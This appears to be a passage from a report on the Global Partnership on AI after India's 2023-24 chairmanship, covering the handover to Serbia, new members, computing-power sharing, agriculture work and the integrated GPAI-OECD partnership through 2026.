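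The longer list did not lead to new commitments. The ministers did not propose tests for advanced AI or any limits on it, and they named the Bletchley and Seoul summits only as initiatives the partnership should seek synergies with. They also did not mention India's plan to share computing power and data, or sustainable agriculture, which they had made a priority in December.

### The handover to Serbia

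In the declaration, the ministers also welcomed Serbia's election as Lead Chair for 2024-25. Joining GPAI to the OECD's AI work complicated the succession. Under the concept note, India and the Slovak Republic, which chaired the OECD's working party on AI governance, would co-chair the Plenary for the rest of 2024. Serbia would chair the ministers' meeting at the end of the year, then share the chair in 2025 with a country the Plenary would choose.

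The first Plenary took place on 12 and 13 November 2024. GPAI's record of the ministers' meeting in December does not name who chaired it, but India and the Slovak Republic probably did. In a Belgrade summit speech that the OECD published as *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), the speaker thanked both countries for steering the new partnership "as co-chairs".

Serbia hosted that summit on 3 and 4 December, and its science minister, Jelena Begović, chaired the Council. Prasada spoke for India. The record lists India as "2024 GPAI Chair" and Serbia and the Slovak Republic as co-chairs for 2025. But GPAI's ministers (2024) wrote in the Belgrade declaration that they had met under the leadership of Serbia and the Slovak Republic "as GPAI Co-Chairs", and the Serbian news agency Tanjug (2024) reported that Serbia had already taken over from India. As in Tokyo and New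 Delhi, the new chair hosted the summit before the old chair's calendar year had ended.

The integrated partnership has no post of Outgoing Support Chair, which would have kept India on the Steering Committee through 2025.

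## Did GPAI go on to do what India had asked for?

India got part of what it wanted. Between December 2023 and late 2026 GPAI gained 18 member countries, but none was a low-income country, and the two middle-income ones joined because they belonged to the OECD. Sustainable agriculture stayed on the agenda, mostly as a subject for panels and workshops. GPAI's declarations and Council records describe no project, fund or facility for sharing computing power or data, although a small one could exist without appearing in them. India pursued similar ideas outside GPAI, through a national AI programme and the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley.

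### What ministers decided after India's year as chair

In Belgrade in December 2024, GPAI's ministers returned to two subjects that they had left out of the July declaration: sustainable agriculture and ways to bridge global divides in AI infrastructure, data and resources. They committed themselves to "evidence-based analysis and development of best practices" on a list of topics that included both. Agriculture had been GPAI's one new priority in 2023, but now it shared the list with employment, privacy, intellectual property, biotechnology and several others. Ministers had also supported India's intention to promote access to computing power and data in 2023, but in Belgrade they committed only to analysis and best practices on the subject.

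The ministers also looked forward to admitting "developing and emerging economies", and they confirmed that the partnership's official name was GPAI. They commended India and the Slovak Republic for their leadership in 2024. Their most specific praise was for India's efforts to bring members and experts together and make GPAI more visible, including through the online meetings it had begun in 2023. According to GPAI's record of the meeting, every delegation supported the text, but one needed more time for domestic approval, so the declaration would count as adopted only when all delegations had completed their approvals.

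The next declaration was supposed to come from Bratislava. The Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025) describes Slovakia's plan for ministers to meet there on 25 and 26 November 2025 and set GPAI's direction for 2026. The draft programme covered computing power, data, agriculture, and how to share AI's benefits with emerging and developing countries, which would have suited India well.

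It is unclear whether the ministers met. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists three events at the Bratislava AI Forum that week: a "High-Level Summit on AI" and two meetings on education. The high-level summit may have been GPAI's under another title. But the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, a list of the Council's declarations, ends with the one from Belgrade.

The Council did meet in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, in a closed session alongside the AI Impact Summit. India's IT ministry was the host, but Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyunghoon, were the co-chairs. GPAI (2026) published a summary of the meeting in which ministers and heads of delegation named these projects among their priorities:

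- tracking more national AI policies, and publishing live data on computing capacity and AI investment
- making it easier for companies to report under the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI
- analysing new developments such as agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision)
- adding open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
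- writing an AI policy toolkit together with countries and organisations outside GPAI
- examining AI's effects on agriculture and other priority sectors

### Who joined

When India became Lead Chair, GPAI had 28 member countries besides the EU. By 2026 it had 46, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

| How they joined | New members | World Bank income group on entry |
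|---|---|---|
| Through the OECD, July 2024 | Chile and 13 European countries | High |
| Through the OECD, July 2024 | Colombia and Costa Rica | Upper middle |
| By application, February 2026 | Malta and Saudi Arabia | High |

Only the last two, Malta and Saudi Arabia, chose GPAI for itself. *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from Malta's economy ministry, announced the country's acceptance on 13 February, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reported Saudi Arabia's on 21 February. Saudi Arabia is GPAI's first Arab member, so its entry did widen the range of regions. Ministers said in New Delhi that they wanted to expand "on the basis of shared values". The founders' phrase was "shared democratic values", which ministers cannot be applying very strictly, since Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy.

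A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts in the subject. It must also pay the annual fee of EUR 20,000 and get the consent of every existing member. New members can no longer endorse a copy of the principles instead of adhering to the Recommendation, which settles a point that the 2024 plan for the union had left open.

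The fee is probably not the main obstacle, since it is less than half of what GPAI used to ask of its members. Finding experts could be harder for a small, poor country. Some applications may also be pending. The OECD considers them on a rolling basis, and its membership page does not list applicants.

India tried to recruit more countries from the Global South. At its July 2024 summit it held a round table for them, where S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said more of them should take part in GPAI. GPAI's report on the summit lists representatives of Brazil, Cuba, Malaysia, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and Sri Lanka. Brazil and Senegal were already members. None of the other seven is on the OECD's 2026 list of members, and Senegal is the only African country on it.

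Some guests wanted a new organisation instead. Namibia's high commissioner called for one dedicated to AI in the Global South, and Morocco's delegates preferred a global one. South Africa's representative complained that most AI forums were in the Global North. GPAI had just moved further into the OECD, which is based in Paris.

Two years later China offered an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, Cuba, and two GPAI members, Brazil and Serbia. Poorer countries were evidently willing to join an AI body, so a general lack of interest does not explain why so few joined GPAI.

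GPAI has done more to help such countries as non-members than to bring them in as members. The policy toolkit on the Council's list is the clearest example. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit*, a summary of a conference session, Costa Rica leads the work, which is meant to give governments, especially in the Global South, self-assessment tools and advice suited to their region. Countries outside GPAI can benefit from the toolkit but have no vote on GPAI's programme.

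### Computing power, data and tools

By India's account, its proposal for shared resources became a GPAI theme. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology writes in its *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025) that India proposed two themes at the 2023 summit, sustainable agriculture and "Collaborative AI for Global Partnership", and that both entered GPAI's agenda.

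The main event on the second theme was a panel at the July 2024 summit. Its speakers came from the OECD, Indian institutions and companies that sell computing power or chips, including Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and AMD. Anirudh Suri, an investor, said that companies with computing resources needed to open them to researchers and start-ups in the Global South. Subi Chaturvedi of the Indian technology company InMobi suggested a roadmap for sharing AI resources.

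Mathieu Marcotte, a director at the Montreal support centre, said more bluntly that there was a gap between the solutions governments agree on and what they carry out. He blamed political unwillingness and too little support for developing countries, and recommended starting with very small projects. His view deserves some weight because his centre had helped run GPAI's projects since the beginning.

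The summit report describes the panel's purpose as identifying "mechanisms to overcome the global AI divide". Its account of the discussion includes no pledge of computing time, data or money. The priorities from February 2026 suggest that GPAI had by then settled on measuring computing capacity. Live data on who has that capacity could help governments plan, but it would not bring a researcher in Senegal any closer to using it.

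GPAI came closest to India's aim with software. India had included tools and software in its 2023 proposal. At the AI Impact Summit, the OECD and several partners launched an open call for open-source tools for checking whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. OECD staff presented the catalogue that will list the tools, and the Council's summary links the work to the summit's Trusted AI Commons. These tools are useful, but they are not the scarce and expensive resources India had emphasised.

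India's $1.25 billion IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, has produced far more computing power than anything India started in GPAI. Abhishek Singh of the IT ministry said at the July summit that almost half of the money would pay for more than 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. By February 2026 the planned number had passed 38,000, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

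But this was a national programme, mainly for Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Kavita Bhatia, who had argued for fairer access across countries in 2023, told the July summit that the mission's dataset platform would put the national interest first. Researchers and academics would get access before others, to train Indian models. This is normal for a government spending its own taxpayers' money. Other governments had the same incentive, which helps to explain why GPAI members were slow to share with one another.

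At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India returned to the idea of sharing AI resources internationally, this time outside GPAI. According to Digital Watch, one session discussed "Maitri", a proposed platform that would give countries shared access to computing power, data and AI models. It closely resembles what India had proposed to GPAI more than two years earlier. This suggests that GPAI had not built such a system, since India would then have had little reason to propose another.

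The summit also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, backed by 25 countries and international organisations, and the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, describes the charter as a voluntary framework for promoting access to AI resources. Neither the charter nor the platform is a GPAI project, so they are evidence of India's continued interest in the subject but provide little evidence about GPAI's record.

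### Agriculture

Agriculture fared better, because GPAI could make progress on it by holding meetings. On 3 April 2024 it held an online meeting on the subject that lasted less than two hours. #semanticClimate's *AI for Sustainable Agriculture* (2024) had announced the meeting as a chance to discuss joint projects among members.

The July summit had a session on farming too. Inma Martinez, who chaired GPAI's experts, argued that countries needed compatible rules for agricultural data. Most of the other speakers described Indian systems, such as AgriStack, a government project to link each farmer's identity with records of land, crops and soil. Others came from companies and institutes that monitor crops or advise farmers on when to spray for pests. These were working projects, but GPAI had not produced them.

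GPAI's summit in Belgrade that December, when India's chairmanship had effectively ended, included a panel on agriculture and climate, according to CEMCA's *Harnessing AI for Agriculture's Green Transition and Climate Resilience* (2024). The secretariat also gave ministers an outline of projects for 2025, but the meeting record does not name the projects, so it is unknown whether any was devoted to agriculture.

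According to OECD's *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs in the Agriculture and Farming Sector*, one GPAI project aimed to produce a web portal documenting five years of AI use in crop and livestock farming. The portal was meant to make independent farmers and cooperatives more willing to try the technology. However, the project may predate India's theme, and GPAI's experts were already working on AI for small businesses, so India's influence on it is doubtful.

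By 2026 much of the basic analysis had still not been done. A few hours after the February Council meeting, the Netherlands and the OECD held a session on AI and food systems at the AI Impact Summit. Marten van den Berg and Sara Rendtorff-Smith built on the session in a mid-2026 OECD blog post, *AI for inclusive and resilient agri-food systems*. They write that GPAI "could take next steps" by examining where AI is helping farmers in different regions. They also suggest studying which agricultural data countries most need to share, which designs work for small farmers, and why so many pilots never spread.

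The post expressed personal views, and GPAI may have had related work under way. But the questions are basic for a body that had made agriculture a priority two and a half years earlier. The post also shows that the Netherlands, the world's second-largest exporter of agricultural products, had become the theme's second sponsor, which makes the theme more likely to continue without India's attention.

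### Does the integrated partnership work?

GPAI's governments think so. At the February 2026 meeting, ministers and heads of delegation praised "the success of the integrated partnership" and said it had connected research and policy. They took the two new members and wider interest in joining as signs of GPAI's growing influence. The choice of co-chairs supports part of this judgement, because Singapore, like Serbia the year before, co-chaired GPAI without being an OECD member.

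The ministers were assessing their own organisation's results, and the summary gives few examples of what had changed for anyone outside the organisation. Several of the priorities they listed extend OECD products, such as its policy database and catalogue of tools. This is a sensible use of the union for an OECD member. But India had wanted GPAI to be the place where countries pooled resources, and the ministers reported no progress on that.

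Critics of India's summit diplomacy have mostly questioned the AI Impact Summit. Singh and colleagues, who are broadly favourable, credit India with a declaration that 92 countries endorsed, including China, Russia and the United States, and with making development a central subject of the summit series. But the declaration relies on voluntary cooperation, and they ask whether the Global AI Impact Commons might become one of many "well-intentioned but underutilized multilateral initiatives". They think the main challenge before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, is to carry out what governments launched in New Delhi.

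Their criticism applies to GPAI only by analogy, because the summit's declaration came from a different group of countries. That group was twice the size of GPAI's membership and did not have to meet GPAI's conditions or pay its fee. India found it easier to get developing countries to agree to a voluntary text than to bring them into the partnership it had chaired.
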